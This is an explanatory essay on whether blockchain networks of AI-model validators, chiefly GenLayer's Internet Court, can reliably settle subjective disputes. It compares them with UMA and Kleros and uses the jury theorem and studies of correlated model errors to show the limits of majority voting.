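# Can a decentralised network of AI models decide subjective questions reliably?

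## What does it mean to decide a subjective question without a trusted judge?

Several blockchain projects offer to use a vote among AI models to settle disputes that ordinary software cannot, such as whether a piece of work was good enough to deserve payment. Independent operators each run a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned from text to answer questions in ordinary language. When a dispute comes in, the network picks a panel of operators at random, each operator's model assesses the evidence, and the majority decides who gets the money. GenLayer, a company that builds one of these networks, sells the service as "Trustless Adjudication". Its documentation lists this alongside the "Trustless Money" of Bitcoin and the "Trustless Computation" of Ethereum, the two best-known blockchains. Adjudication is much harder than the other two to provide without trust, because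 of the limits on what a blockchain can check.

### Smart contracts and the oracle problem

A blockchain is a public record that many computers share. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a bulletin board where people can add messages but nobody can remove them. A smart contract is a program on that record that holds money and releases it automatically when certain conditions are met. Validators, the participants who run the network's software, each re-run the program on the same inputs. The same inputs always give the same output, so honest validators reach the same result, and anyone can check it by repeating the calculation. Many networks also require validators to deposit money, called a stake, and take some of it away if they cheat, a penalty called slashing.

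Suppose a client locks $500 in a smart contract for an article "of publishable quality, on the agreed subject, by Friday". The contract can hold the money and check whether the deadline has passed. It cannot check whether the client received an article, or whether the article is any good, because a smart contract can use only data that someone has already put on the blockchain. Whatever supplies the missing information is called an oracle. The developer Mike Hearn was already using the term in connection with Bitcoin in 2011.

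*Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) describes a central contradiction in using oracles. People use a blockchain to avoid relying on a middleman, but the oracle is a middleman. The blockchain can guarantee that nobody alters a report once it has arrived, but not that the report was true. Allen and colleagues make the same point using the example of a weather forecast for New York. An oracle can prove that the forecast came from a particular website, but the forecast's accuracy depends on how good the website is.

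Caldarelli calls the problem epistemological, meaning it concerns how anyone could know the answer, not only how to transmit it. The history he gives supports this. Oraclize, an early service, attached cryptographic proof that nobody had tampered with the data in transit, but this didn't show whether the data was right at the source. Orisi, a design for Bitcoin, used several reporters instead of one, but reporters can collude, and one person can pose as many. Truthcoin (2014) tried to make honest reporting more profitable than lying.

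### Paying people to vote

Two systems now in use work along the lines of Truthcoin, with human voters. UMA handles disputed bets for Polymarket, a large market where people bet on world events. Its system treats an answer as true unless somebody objects. Anyone may propose an answer to an open question by posting a bond, and anyone else may challenge it within a set period by posting another. UMA says that 99.8% of requests end there, without a vote. (That figure mostly measures silence. It shows that nobody thought an objection worth the bond, which is only weak evidence that the answers were right.)

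A challenge sends the question to people who have staked UMA's token. They have 24 hours to vote in secret and another 24 to reveal their votes, which are weighted in proportion to each voter's stake. An outcome needs the support of 65% of all staked tokens. If none reaches 65%, the question moves to the next round. According to UMA's *FAQs*, a disputed question takes two to four days to resolve, and anyone who votes for a losing answer or doesn't vote loses about 0.1% of their stake to the majority.

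Kleros works more like a jury. *Kleros* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2020) illustrates this with an imagined case similar to the $500 article. A French entrepreneur hires a Guatemalan programmer to build a website and finds the result much worse than she expected. Their contract names Kleros as arbitrator and lists the possible rulings, such as refunding her, paying him or giving him another week. Three jurors are drawn at random from people who have staked tokens in a section of Kleros that specialises in website quality, and a larger stake gives a higher chance of selection. The jurors get the evidence and three days to decide. They vote without seeing each other's votes, and the option with the most votes wins. Jurors on the winning side share the fees and the losing jurors' deposits. A party who dislikes the result can pay for an appeal, and the final appeal determines which jurors count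 as having been right.

Both systems pay voters for siding with the majority, and their designers justify this with an idea from the game theorist Thomas Schelling. Two strangers who must meet in New York tomorrow, but cannot talk beforehand, will each look for the place the other is most likely to choose, which Schelling called a focal point. The designers hope that the truth is also a focal point, so that a voter who expects others to vote for the true answer does best by voting for it too. Writers disagree about the focal point even in this standard example. Lesaege and colleagues say that most people choose the information booth at Grand Central Terminal at noon, while Hochgürtel (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, an article that takes a critical view, suggests Times Square at noon.

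### What "trustless" promises

In a "trustless" system, no single person or company has to be trustworthy, but people still have to trust the rules, the incentives and the mass of participants. A manifesto by Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin and two colleagues urges developers to build on mathematics and consensus instead of on people or platforms, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum’s ‘Trustless Manifesto’ and the return to first principles*. Mathematics can handle nearly all of a money transfer, but it helps little in judging the $500 article. Cryptography can keep the votes secret and prevent anyone from changing them afterwards, but the voters still have to judge the prose.

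UMA calls its system trustless on economic grounds. An attacker would need 65% of the tokens, and a false verdict would destroy much of their value before the attacker could sell, since withdrawing a stake takes a week. Someone who relies on this argument still has to believe that no group of holders already controls that much of the vote, that the price would fall, and that the voters know the right answer. The risk of losing money may discourage bribery, but it does much less to prevent voters from honestly misreading the question.

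Allen and colleagues informally define "decentralised" as having no entity, or small cluster of entities, with meaningful control. Decentralisation makes a takeover harder, because an attacker has to win over many parties instead of one, but it doesn't make those parties better informed. If the voters are AI models, users also depend on the companies that trained them. Caldarelli, who considers AI as a component of oracles in general, thinks it can help filter out bad data, but that trust is still needed because a model works from inputs it cannot verify.

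### Three kinds of question

The conditions in the $500 agreement call for different kinds of judgement. Whether the article arrived by Friday is a factual question. The email log would settle it, and so would a record on the blockchain if the agreement had required the writer to register the file there.

Whether the article is on the agreed subject is an interpretive question. Suppose the agreed subject was "the economics of offshore wind" and the writer sent a piece mostly about fishermen who object to the turbines. The client and the writer can agree on every fact about the article and still disagree about whether it fits that description.

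Whether the article is publishable is an evaluative question, about how good it is. Two experienced editors could agree on what the article contains and what the brief meant, and still disagree about whether to print it.

These categories overlap. If the client lives in Tokyo and the writer in Lima, Friday ends fourteen hours later for the writer, so "by Friday" needs interpretation. Parties can also turn an evaluative condition into a factual one by naming a test, such as whether a particular magazine accepts the piece. This makes the verdict much easier to check, but it changes the question. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an essay by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall for the venture capital firm's research lab, gives an example from betting on when a US government shutdown would end. The rules used a government website as the test. The president signed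 the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't change until the 13th, and people who had correctly picked the 12th lost their money.

Real disputes often mix the categories. Hall describes a market that attracted over $200 million in bets on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. Photographs showed what he wore, so the argument was about what the word "suit" meant. In another market, on Venezuela's presidential election, the government declared one winner while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. This raised both a factual question that is very hard to check from outside (who got more votes) and an interpretive one (whether the bet should follow the official announcement or credible press reports).

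The companies in this field tend to call all of this "subjective". GenLayer lists content moderation, claim assessment and quality evaluation together under "Subjective Decisions", although an insurance claim may depend only on whether a flight was late. Elsewhere, GenLayer's example of a subjective question is whether the Mona Lisa is the most beautiful painting in the world. UMA prefers "intersubjective", which it defines as lying between hard facts and personal opinion. One of its examples is whether the Eagles won the Super Bowl, which is a hard fact and is difficult only because a smart contract cannot look it up unaided.

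The loose usage matters when a company reports its system's accuracy. A network could be right about every football result for ten years, and the client with $500 at stake would learn almost nothing from that record about how well the network judges prose.

### Correct, agreed and binding

A verdict is correct if it matches the ground truth, an answer that doesn't depend on what the voters say. It is agreed if enough voters gave it, and binding if the parties have accepted that it will settle the matter. A panel might vote four to one that the article was late, even though the upload record shows it arrived on time on Thursday. The verdict would be agreed and wrong but still binding, so the contract would return the $500 to the client. Parties can also agree to be bound by a coin toss, which involves no vote and isn't meant to find the correct answer.

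UMA's documentation treats the first two as the same. It says that majority consensus determines the correct vote, and its front page calls the system UMA's "decentralized truth machine". By that definition, the majority can never be wrong. In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported on Garrick Wilhelm, a Canadian who had bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. Israel then made a truce with the Lebanese government, and 87% of the voting tokens went to the view that this covered Hezbollah. Wilhelm had read the rules closely and thought the voters had misread them. The size of the majority cannot settle whether he was right, because his complaint was about the majority's reading.

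Hochgürtel and the Oxford law professor Horst Eidenmüller argue that the disputes that reach such votes disproportionately lack a focal point, because people usually settle disputes with obvious answers themselves. Where there is a focal point, it may be a shared prejudice or a common mistake, and a voter who expects others to make the mistake has a reason to make it too. The result can be, in the article's words, "perfectly stable and perfectly wrong". The argument shows that voters can agree on a wrong answer, but it gives no evidence of how often they do.

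"Binding" also has two senses. A smart contract pays out as soon as the verdict arrives, so the verdict takes effect whether or not a court would enforce it. A verdict can also be legally binding. Courts in more than 170 jurisdictions can enforce an arbitrator's award under the New York Convention of 1958, and Hochgürtel quotes Kleros as claiming that its process qualifies as legally binding arbitration. Hochgürtel rejects the claim because arbitrators must look for the best-justified answer and deliberate over reasons, while Kleros pays its jurors to predict each other's votes. Kleros was more careful in its own 2020 paper, where it used "arbitrate" informally and described the legal status of its rulings as a subject of research. For the $500 article, legal force would matter mainly if the loser went to court to get the money back.

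The value of a panel's verdict therefore depends on when agreement among its members is evidence that the answer is correct. Where it is not, the value depends on whether agreement still gives the parties a good reason to accept the answer as binding.

### Replacing the voters with models

Models are appealing partly because they are fast. A human vote takes days, and GenLayer advertises a "machine-speed" alternative for disputes between AI agents that buy from and sell to each other. People also need to be paid, and three people who read a long article properly and compare it with the brief will want a noticeable share of the $500. Allen and colleagues accept that models could make disputes faster and cheaper to resolve, but the now-old models in the tests they cite made clearly more errors than people did.

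Hall's essay adds that a model has no conflict of interest, because it owns no tokens and places no bets. UMA's voters may bet on the questions they decide. The Wall Street Journal found at least one voter with money on the outcome in nearly a fifth of Polymarket disputes over a year, although the foundation that oversees UMA says it has seen no credible evidence of manipulation. Hall proposes that each contract specify a named model and an exact prompt at the outset, so that everyone can inspect them before putting money in. He admits that the model will sometimes misread a news report or invent a fact, but argues that it "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable", since traders who know its tendencies can allow for them.

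That is a reason to accept the verdict as binding, but it largely doesn't address whether the verdict is correct. It also suits professional traders better than it suits a writer with one article to sell, who has had no chance to learn how the model tends to decide. And a single locked model is still a single judge, made by one company. GenLayer spreads that dependence by having one validator propose a result and others vote on it, with an appeal to a larger panel. But this brings people back into the process, because the operator who runs a model has a financial stake in how the vote comes out, even though the model does not.

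## How does a network of AI validators reach a verdict?

Every dispute on GenLayer's network begins with what GenLayer calls an Intelligent Contract, a Python program written before the parties disagreed. Unlike ordinary smart contracts, Intelligent Contracts can download web pages and send text or images to a language model. For the $500 article on offshore wind, the contract would contain the money, the deadline, the guidelines the client and writer agreed on, and the question for the models to answer if the client refuses to pay.

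The parties may not have to supply much. Heurist's catalogue of skills for AI agents (2026) lists a trial version of Internet Court, a dispute service that runs on GenLayer. An Internet Court agreement consists of a statement, some guidelines and definitions of the evidence. If both parties agree on the outcome, the contract settles at once. If they don't, they submit their evidence and a panel of models returns one of three answers: party A, party B or "undetermined". The panel can't award half the fee or an extra week of revisions, whereas Kleros's jurors could have given the Guatemalan programmer more time.

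### From the draw to the vote

Suppose the client says the article is unpublishable and the writer takes the case to the network. The network draws five validators at random, according to *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud*, a July 2026 article in Forbes's Croatian edition. Under rules GenLayer published in June 2026, each validator must have staked at least 42,000 GEN, the network's token.

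Accounts of which models are on the panel are not quite consistent. Forbes Hrvatska reports that each of the five validators uses a different model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. blocmates' *GenLayer* (2025) reports that every validator runs a model of its own choice. If operators choose freely and the draw is random, some panels will contain duplicates. For example, if 40% of operators in a large network picked the same model, at least three of the five validators would run it in about 32% of draws.

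One of the five validators becomes the leader. Its software downloads the article, sends it to its model in a prompt with the guidelines, and proposes the result, perhaps "7 out of 10". The other four normally do the same work themselves, compare their result with the leader's, and submit an encrypted vote to accept or reject the proposal. The validators reveal their votes only after everyone has committed to one, so nobody can copy another validator's vote, although they all see the leader's proposal before voting.

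If a majority accepts the proposal, it becomes the provisional verdict. If a majority rejects it, the network picks a new leader and tries again. If every available leader has had a turn and no proposal has been accepted, the case becomes "undetermined", according to GenLayer's *Transaction execution*. (Here the word means that the network failed to agree, whereas Internet Court's models can return "undetermined" as an answer.) The contract's records then stay unchanged, so the $500 stays locked up unless the contract's author has provided another way to release it.

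GenLayer has also claimed that the validators are guaranteed to reach consensus because their number is always odd. An odd number rules out a tie over any one proposal, but a panel can still reject one proposal after another. Suppose five models rate the article 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the contract accepts scores that are up to one point apart. Whichever model led, the other four would reject its score. A panel is much less likely to get stuck on a yes-or-no question, since if it rejects "pay the writer", it will probably accept "refund the client" from the next leader.

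### When two answers count as the same

Ordinary blockchains rely on exact matches, which rarely work for written answers. Two language models will almost never write the same paragraph about an article, and one model may not write the same paragraph twice. Gensyn, a rival project, makes a single model's run exactly repeatable, according to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*. GenLayer instead lets the outputs differ and tests whether they are close enough. It calls this the Equivalence Principle, under which two answers can be "different in form yet equivalent in meaning".

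GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle* describes several tests a contract's developer can choose from to decide whether two answers are equivalent. The strictest requires an exact match, which suits a football score. Another compares only the fields that matter, so two models must name the same winner but can explain it differently. For numbers, the developer can set a tolerance, such as 2% for a price that may move between two readings. For longer answers, a validator can give its model both texts and a rule in plain English, such as that the outcomes must match but the reasoning may differ. The model then replies true or false, depending on whether the texts satisfy the rule.

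GenLayer's quality-scoring example resembles the $500 article case. A model rates a submission from 0 to 10 against guidelines, and a validator accepts the leader's score if its own score is within one point. A score of 0 means rejection and must be matched exactly, so that the one-point tolerance cannot turn a rejection into an acceptance.

Suppose the contract pays the writer for any score of 7 or more. The leader's model gives the article a 7, and the other four give it 6, 6, 6 and 8. All four are within a point of the leader, so the panel accepts the 7 unanimously and the writer is paid, even though three of the five models scored the article below 7. If one of those three had been the leader, the proposed score would have been 6, three of the other four would have accepted it, and the client would have got a refund. The same five scores can therefore produce opposite verdicts, depending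 on which validator is drawn as leader.

An author can avoid this by converting each score into "pay" or "refund" and comparing those, which fits GenLayer's advice to compare decisions or score bands. The leader's "pay" would then lose, because only the validator with an 8 agrees with it. But the author has to notice the problem, because GenLayer's example protects only the boundary at 0, and anyone who adds another boundary has to protect it themselves.

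In a looser test, validators read the source material and check the leader's answer against written criteria, without having to produce their own answer. GenLayer recommended this for subjective tasks in an older version of its software kit. It now calls the method rare, suggests it for things like summaries, and advises against it in most cases that involve scoring or settling payments. The newer advice is better for the $500 article. Editors who disagree about a piece may still regard each other's opinions as reasonable, so validators who checked only for reasonableness could accept whichever opinion the leader proposed.

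Validator operators also have some influence over the test. When a contract uses one of GenLayer's built-in templates to compare answers, each operator can rewrite the template for its own model. GenLayer presents this as a way to improve judgement over time without changing the contract. However, two validators may apply different standards when deciding whether answers in the same case match, and those standards can change after the parties have signed. Andrew Hall's proposal to fix the model and the prompt at the outset would give the parties much more certainty about what they are agreeing to.

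The network stores only the leader's result. In the quality-scoring example, that result includes a short written analysis, which the validators don't compare with their own. Suppose the leader's model marks the article down for weak sources, while the others mark it down for clumsy prose, and the validators accept the score. The contract then records the leader's remarks about sources, and a writer who reads them may mistake one model's reasons for the panel's.

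### Who writes the question

GenLayer's *Wizard of Coin Contract* is a teaching example in which adventurers try to get a valuable coin from a wizard. The program first records that the wizard has the coin. When an adventurer sends a request, the program inserts it into a prompt in which the model plays a wizard guarding a gold coin and must decide whether to hand it over. The model must answer "true" or "false" in a field named "give_coin". The leader runs the prompt and proposes the answer it gets. Each validator runs the same prompt and accepts the proposal if its own answer matches. If the accepted answer is "true", the program records that the wizard no longer has the coin.

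The contract's author wrote both the prompt and the test for a match. The current prompt gives no reason to keep the coin or to give it away, so the models have to find their own standard and might disagree about a touching request. An older version of the GenLayer page included the instruction "Do not under any circumstances give them the coin." With that instruction, a panel of five models, or five hundred, would probably refuse nearly every request. Their agreement would show that models can follow an instruction, but not much about whether the adventurer deserved the coin.

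The test that validators apply to the leader's answer matters just as much. GenLayer warns developers against a test that accepts whatever the leader proposes, and against the subtler mistake of checking only the answer's format. Its example is a contract that classifies something as authentic, suspicious or inconclusive. The faulty test checks only that the leader chose one of those words, gave a confidence between 0 and 100 and wrote a summary. Any answer in that format would pass, so the leader would decide alone, even though the public record would show a unanimous vote.

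A contract for the $500 article could have the validators decide whether the piece is publishable, whether a national magazine would print it, or whether it has faults that an editor couldn't fix in an hour. A competent but dull draft might pass the first and third tests and fail the second. The verdict can also depend on whether the question is about quality or faults. A cautious model might decline to affirm that a borderline article "is of publishable quality", which would favour the client, but also decline to affirm that it "has faults that make it unpublishable", which would favour the writer.

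The parties could draft the wording together, but a company that commissions hundreds of articles will probably write one contract for all its writers and refuse to negotiate it. A writer could object to the prompt before signing, if he can follow Python and guess how several models will respond to it. After signing, he can't fix a slanted question by appealing, because an appeal puts the same question and the same test to more validators, which only corrects for an unlucky draw of validators.

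### Appeals and finality

After a majority accepts a proposal, anyone can appeal by posting a bond, including people not involved in the case. Forbes Hrvatska puts the time limit at 30 minutes, which is plenty for two AI agents but not always for people. If the client in Tokyo gets a verdict at 4 p.m., the writer in Lima gets it at 2 a.m. and may still be asleep when the time limit expires. He would need software that watches the case and can appeal for him.

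Somebody also has to pay for the extra computation, and the appeal may not go ahead if the money falls short. The user who submitted the case can include money in advance, and the appellant or any third party can add more. According to GenLayer's *Finality*, developers can set a minimum so that important cases always have enough.

GenLayer's *Appeals Process* describes an appeal in two steps. First, new validators join the original group and consider whether the verdict needs another look. If they agree that it does, a new leader produces a fresh evaluation, which the old and new validators review together. Forbes Hrvatska puts this combined panel at 11 validators, which would mean the original five and six newcomers. If the appeal doesn't resolve the matter, the number of validators roughly doubles in each further round until a majority agrees or every validator on the network has taken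 part. Eleven is twice five plus one, so the same pattern would give 23 validators in the next round and then 47.

GenLayer's accounts differ on whether the original validators vote on an appeal. In its general overview, an appeal goes to "a fresh, larger validator set", while on its appeals page, the old and new validators decide together. The difference could matter a great deal to a writer who appeals. Suppose the original five would all vote the same way again, and each new validator independently has a 60% chance of siding with the writer. The writer needs six of the 11 votes.

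| Panel that hears the appeal | New votes the writer needs | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 11 new validators | 6 of 11 | 75% |
| Original five, who had split 3–2 against him, plus six new | 4 of 6 | 54% |
| Original five, who had split 4–1 against him, plus six new | 5 of 6 | 23% |
| Original five, who had voted 5–0 against him, plus six new | 6 of 6 | 5% |

The 60% figure is invented, and the effect would be weaker if the models changed their answers when they ran again. But if the original validators keep their votes, an appeal against a unanimous verdict is unlikely to succeed in the second round, even when most of the new validators think the verdict was wrong. The writer would have to pay for a third round, in which the original five would be a small minority of the 23 validators.

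An appellant who is judged "correct" receives a reward, and one who is judged wrong may lose the bond. "Correct" means that the larger panel agreed with the appellant, since the network has no independent answer to check against.

If nobody appeals in time, the verdict becomes final. Contracts that use language models or web data have a longer waiting period than those that only calculate, since their results are more open to challenge. A user can avoid the wait by paying for every validator on the network to judge the case, which makes the result final immediately. This works only if no earlier AI verdict that might affect the same records is still open to appeal. If a panel later reverses an earlier verdict, the network has to recompute whatever came after it, including results that users had already treated as final. If a writer received the $500 and immediately committed it to another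 contract, the network might have to run both transactions again.

### What a validator can lose money for

GenLayer lists two grounds for slashing a validator's stake, which are missing the deadline to process a case and missing the deadline to respond during an appeal. It does not list voting with the minority or giving a bad judgement, though a reader who knows UMA or Kleros might expect it to. The amount slashed depends on the violation, and the penalty becomes final only after the appeal window closes.

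GenLayer may intend to penalise other things too, because it introduces the two grounds as examples of harmful behaviour and says the penalty should deter malicious or negligent conduct without punishing honest mistakes too harshly. But under the published grounds, a validator whose model misses the deadline loses money even if the model read the article carefully, and there is no penalty for a model that skims the article and returns a 7 on time.

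UMA and Kleros both take money from voters on the losing side. GenLayer's slashing rules don't, which removes one reason for validators to guess how others will vote and helps when the minority is right. But the rules also don't directly penalise validators for using a cheap model or approving every proposal without reading it. Under these rules, only the appellant risks money on the merits of the verdict.

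### Internet Court

GenLayer's main application is Internet Court, which a group of 27 companies launched on 10 July 2026. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) describes it as an open standard that combines payment, escrow and dispute resolution, so that two AI agents can make a deal, lock up the money and settle any disagreement in one place. The GenLayer Foundation leads the group, which includes the crypto exchange OKX. MetaMask, which makes a widely used crypto wallet, also supports the project.

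Companies such as Coinbase and Google have published standards that let AI agents pay and talk to each other, but GenLayer says these standards don't provide a way to resolve disputes, and the service is meant to fill that gap. David Riudor, who runs the foundation, told Forbes Hrvatska that the technology is most useful for small deals, where hiring a lawyer makes no sense but doing nothing is still costly. Albert Castellana, chief executive of GenLayer Labs, which built the network, said they were not trying to compete with the justice system. He gave the example of a $10,000 dispute that isn't worth a lawyer's fee but that Internet Court might settle for a few cents.

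That price looks possible for a simple case. If a verdict cost five cents, each of five validators would have one cent to pay for a model to read the evidence. That is enough for a cheap model to read a short article, but tight for an expensive model reading a long file. If the case were appealed through panels of 5, 11 and 23 validators, the 39 readings would cost 39 cents at the same rate, still far less than $500. But Castellana's estimate was a forecast about a service still in testing, and operators who have to earn a living from their validators may want more.

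Forbes Hrvatska reports that Internet Court's panel takes a few minutes. With the 30-minute window, an uncontested verdict could be final in well under an hour, while a vote at UMA takes days.

In July 2026, Castellana said the network was handling about 350,000 transactions a day, or 20,000 to 25,000 decisions. That is 14 to 18 transactions per decision, which is plausible if each proposal, vote and reveal counts separately. The figures come from the company and describe a network in beta testing. They count decisions of every kind and don't show how many involved two parties who really disagreed about money, or how many were right.

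The public version had not launched yet. The company planned to release it later in 2026, along with the token, and to let anyone become a validator. The test volume shows that the software can process many cases, but not how validators will behave when there is something to gain. Slashing is a weak threat while the staked tokens have no market price, and there is little reason to bribe a panel while little money depends on its verdicts.

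Forbes Hrvatska describes only one current user in any detail: Collective Memory, a social platform that rewards people for posting photographs, videos and reports of events as they happen. When someone challenges a post as a possible fake, such as a video of a bombed school in Gaza, the platform sends the case to GenLayer. The models look at when and where the post was made, related posts and the user's earlier activity, and the panel decides whether to treat the post as authentic.

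This question is hard but factual. A journalist who later visited the school could prove the panel wrong about whether the video shows what the user claims. The founders' plans go beyond such questions. In one of their scenarios, a shop owner's AI agent orders a logo from a designer's agent, and a reverse image search then suggests that the designer copied it. Castellana also said that some of the largest prediction markets were evaluating the system while waiting for the full launch.

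GenLayer bases its case for using several models instead of one on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about when a larger group of independent judges is more likely to be right. Lindsay Lin, chief operating officer of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, expects people to use AI for small disputes. But she told Forbes Hrvatska that many models may be very similar because they share training data and patterns of error, while people are usually more independent.

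## When is a majority of models more reliable than one?

The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem, which applies to questions with two possible answers, in 1785. It assumes that one answer is correct, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If all three conditions hold, a larger panel is right more often than a smaller one, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows.

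Suppose each of five models has an 80% chance of judging correctly whether the $500 article is on the agreed subject. All five are right 32.8% of the time, exactly four are right 41.0% of the time and exactly three are right 20.5% of the time, so the majority is right 94.2% of the time. With 11 models, the likely size of a first appeal on GenLayer, the majority is right 98.8% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, a majority is less reliable than one model when each model is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 31.7% of the time, and a majority of 11 is right 24.7% of the time.

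The theorem requires that a question have a correct answer. Whether the article arrived by Friday clearly has one, and whether it is on the agreed subject may. If no fact makes an article publishable or unpublishable, the theorem doesn't apply to that question. Even for questions of fact, it is doubtful that validators are independent if they share models or training data.

### How many votes a panel is worth

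Statisticians measure this dependence with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if the models are always right and wrong together. When every pair in a panel of N has the same correlation, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of the share of right votes, where a right vote counts as 1 and a wrong vote as 0. If a single vote has variance σ², the share has variance σ²/N with N independent voters and σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N with correlated voters. The variance shrinks as the panel grows, but much more slowly when the voters are correlated. The formula gives the number of independent voters whose share would have the same variance as the correlated panel's.

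At ρ = 0.6, five validators count as about 1.47 independent votes and 1,001 validators as about 1.67. Adding more validators cannot raise the total above 1/ρ, which is also about 1.67 here.

How often the majority is right depends on how the errors are spread across cases. The formula that gives 1.5 or 1.7 voters measures only how much the vote varies from case to case, so putting those figures into Condorcet's calculation would not give the majority's accuracy.

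### Easy cases and hard cases

Suppose 90% of a network's cases are easy, and each model decides an easy case correctly with probability 0.9. The other 10% are hard, and each model decides a hard case correctly with probability only 0.2. A hard case might be an article that opens with two paragraphs on the finances of offshore wind, followed by twenty on fishermen. No model influences another, so their errors within each case are independent.

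| Models voting | Easy cases right | Hard cases right | All cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 20.0% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 89.8% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 1.2% | 90.1% |
| 23 | almost 100% | 0.1% | 90.0% |

Five models do much better than one, but accuracy levels off near 90% with larger panels, because they get nearly every easy case right and nearly every hard case wrong. On the hard tenth of cases, the chance of a wrong verdict rises with each appeal, from 80% with one model to 94.2% with five and 98.8% with 11. A writer who loses one of these cases and pays for an appeal will probably get the same wrong verdict. He also can't tell from the vote that his case was hard, since easy and hard cases can both produce lopsided majorities.

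The correlation in this example is about 0.31, entirely because the hard cases are hard for every model. Suppose each model in a second network is always right on 60% of cases and right 57% of the time on the other 40%. A single model is again right about 83% of the time, and the correlation is again about 0.31. But the models are more likely to be right than wrong on every case, so a large enough panel would be right nearly every time. The panel would have to be very large, since five models are right only 85% of the time. The two networks have the same individual accuracy and the same effective number of votes, but only the first levels off at 90% as models are added.

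Real cases don't divide neatly into two classes. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, let difficulty vary smoothly and still found a ceiling. In their model, each voter's error depends partly on a factor that all the voters share and partly on chance. If α is the accuracy of one voter and ρ the strength of the shared factor, even an endless panel with the best possible way of combining votes is wrong with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They estimated an average ρ of 0.55 for 12 models on medical questions. For models that are right 80% of the time, that gives a ceiling of about 87%. (This ρ describes hidden tendencies to err, not the votes themselves, so it can't go into the formula for effective votes.)

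Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, studied the simplest kind of panel, in which every voter is a copy of the same model. They proved that as copies are added, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often, so accuracy levels off at the share of questions where that answer is correct. They also ran 13 fairly small models, in teams of up to 30 copies, on tests of maths, science and general knowledge. The theory predicted the teams' accuracy to within half a percentage point on average. Going from two copies to 30 raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the test.

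Most of these models had to answer before giving their reasons. Two that reasoned first gained 7.2 and 2.8 points when the team grew from one copy to 30. Reasoning makes a model's answers vary more from run to run, which leaves more variation for a vote to average out. Validators running current reasoning models might therefore gain more than the averages, but the ceiling would still apply.

### How often different models share a mistake

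Panels of different models should do better than copies of one model, provided the models have different weaknesses. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions, and 349 models on 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options. The models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, compared with the 33% and 13% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random.

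Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or used the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even across companies. Upgrading every validator to a stronger model would therefore improve each vote but probably make the remaining errors more alike.

These percentages show how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. They don't show how often both are wrong at once, so they are not values of ρ. In a dispute with only two outcomes, such as paying the writer or refunding the client, two wrong models always give the same answer, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong on the same cases.

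Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to rating an article against a brief. They compared the models' ratings with their own. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, because if a person rates a résumé oddly, all the models will seem to err in the same direction.

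They then simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the choices had been independent. A rejected applicant who tries the next employer is much like a writer who appeals to a new set of validators.

Recent models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 expert-checked, four-option questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have scored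 at least 98%.

The average model in Manrique and colleagues' study scored 74.6%, and the majority vote of all 15 models beat a randomly chosen one by almost ten points on average. Only four models did better alone than the majority. The study concludes that majority voting doesn't help, which is true if the alternative is the best model. But a vote is useful to people who can't tell the good models from the bad ones. People who can would do better to name a model in their contract, as Andrew Hall suggests.

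Some of the questions that nearly every model missed referred to a document the models hadn't been given, or to a court ruling issued after their training. A network whose validators can download documents could avoid those errors. The models also tended to choose more concrete answers over options such as "both" and "none of the above". If that tendency carries over to Internet Court, its panels may return "undetermined" less often than they should.

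*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ. Nine models from seven companies each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. This is similar to asking whether an article fits an agreed description. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. Five models were worth 2.0, and a panel of any size with that correlation would be worth at most 2.6.

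All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, about one in 11. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been right 99.99% of the time. More complex ways of combining the votes helped little, even when Kohli used the answer key to set the weights.

Kohli's results give some support to Lindsay Lin's suspicion that people are more independent than models. By the same measure, the human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the answer key was their own majority view.

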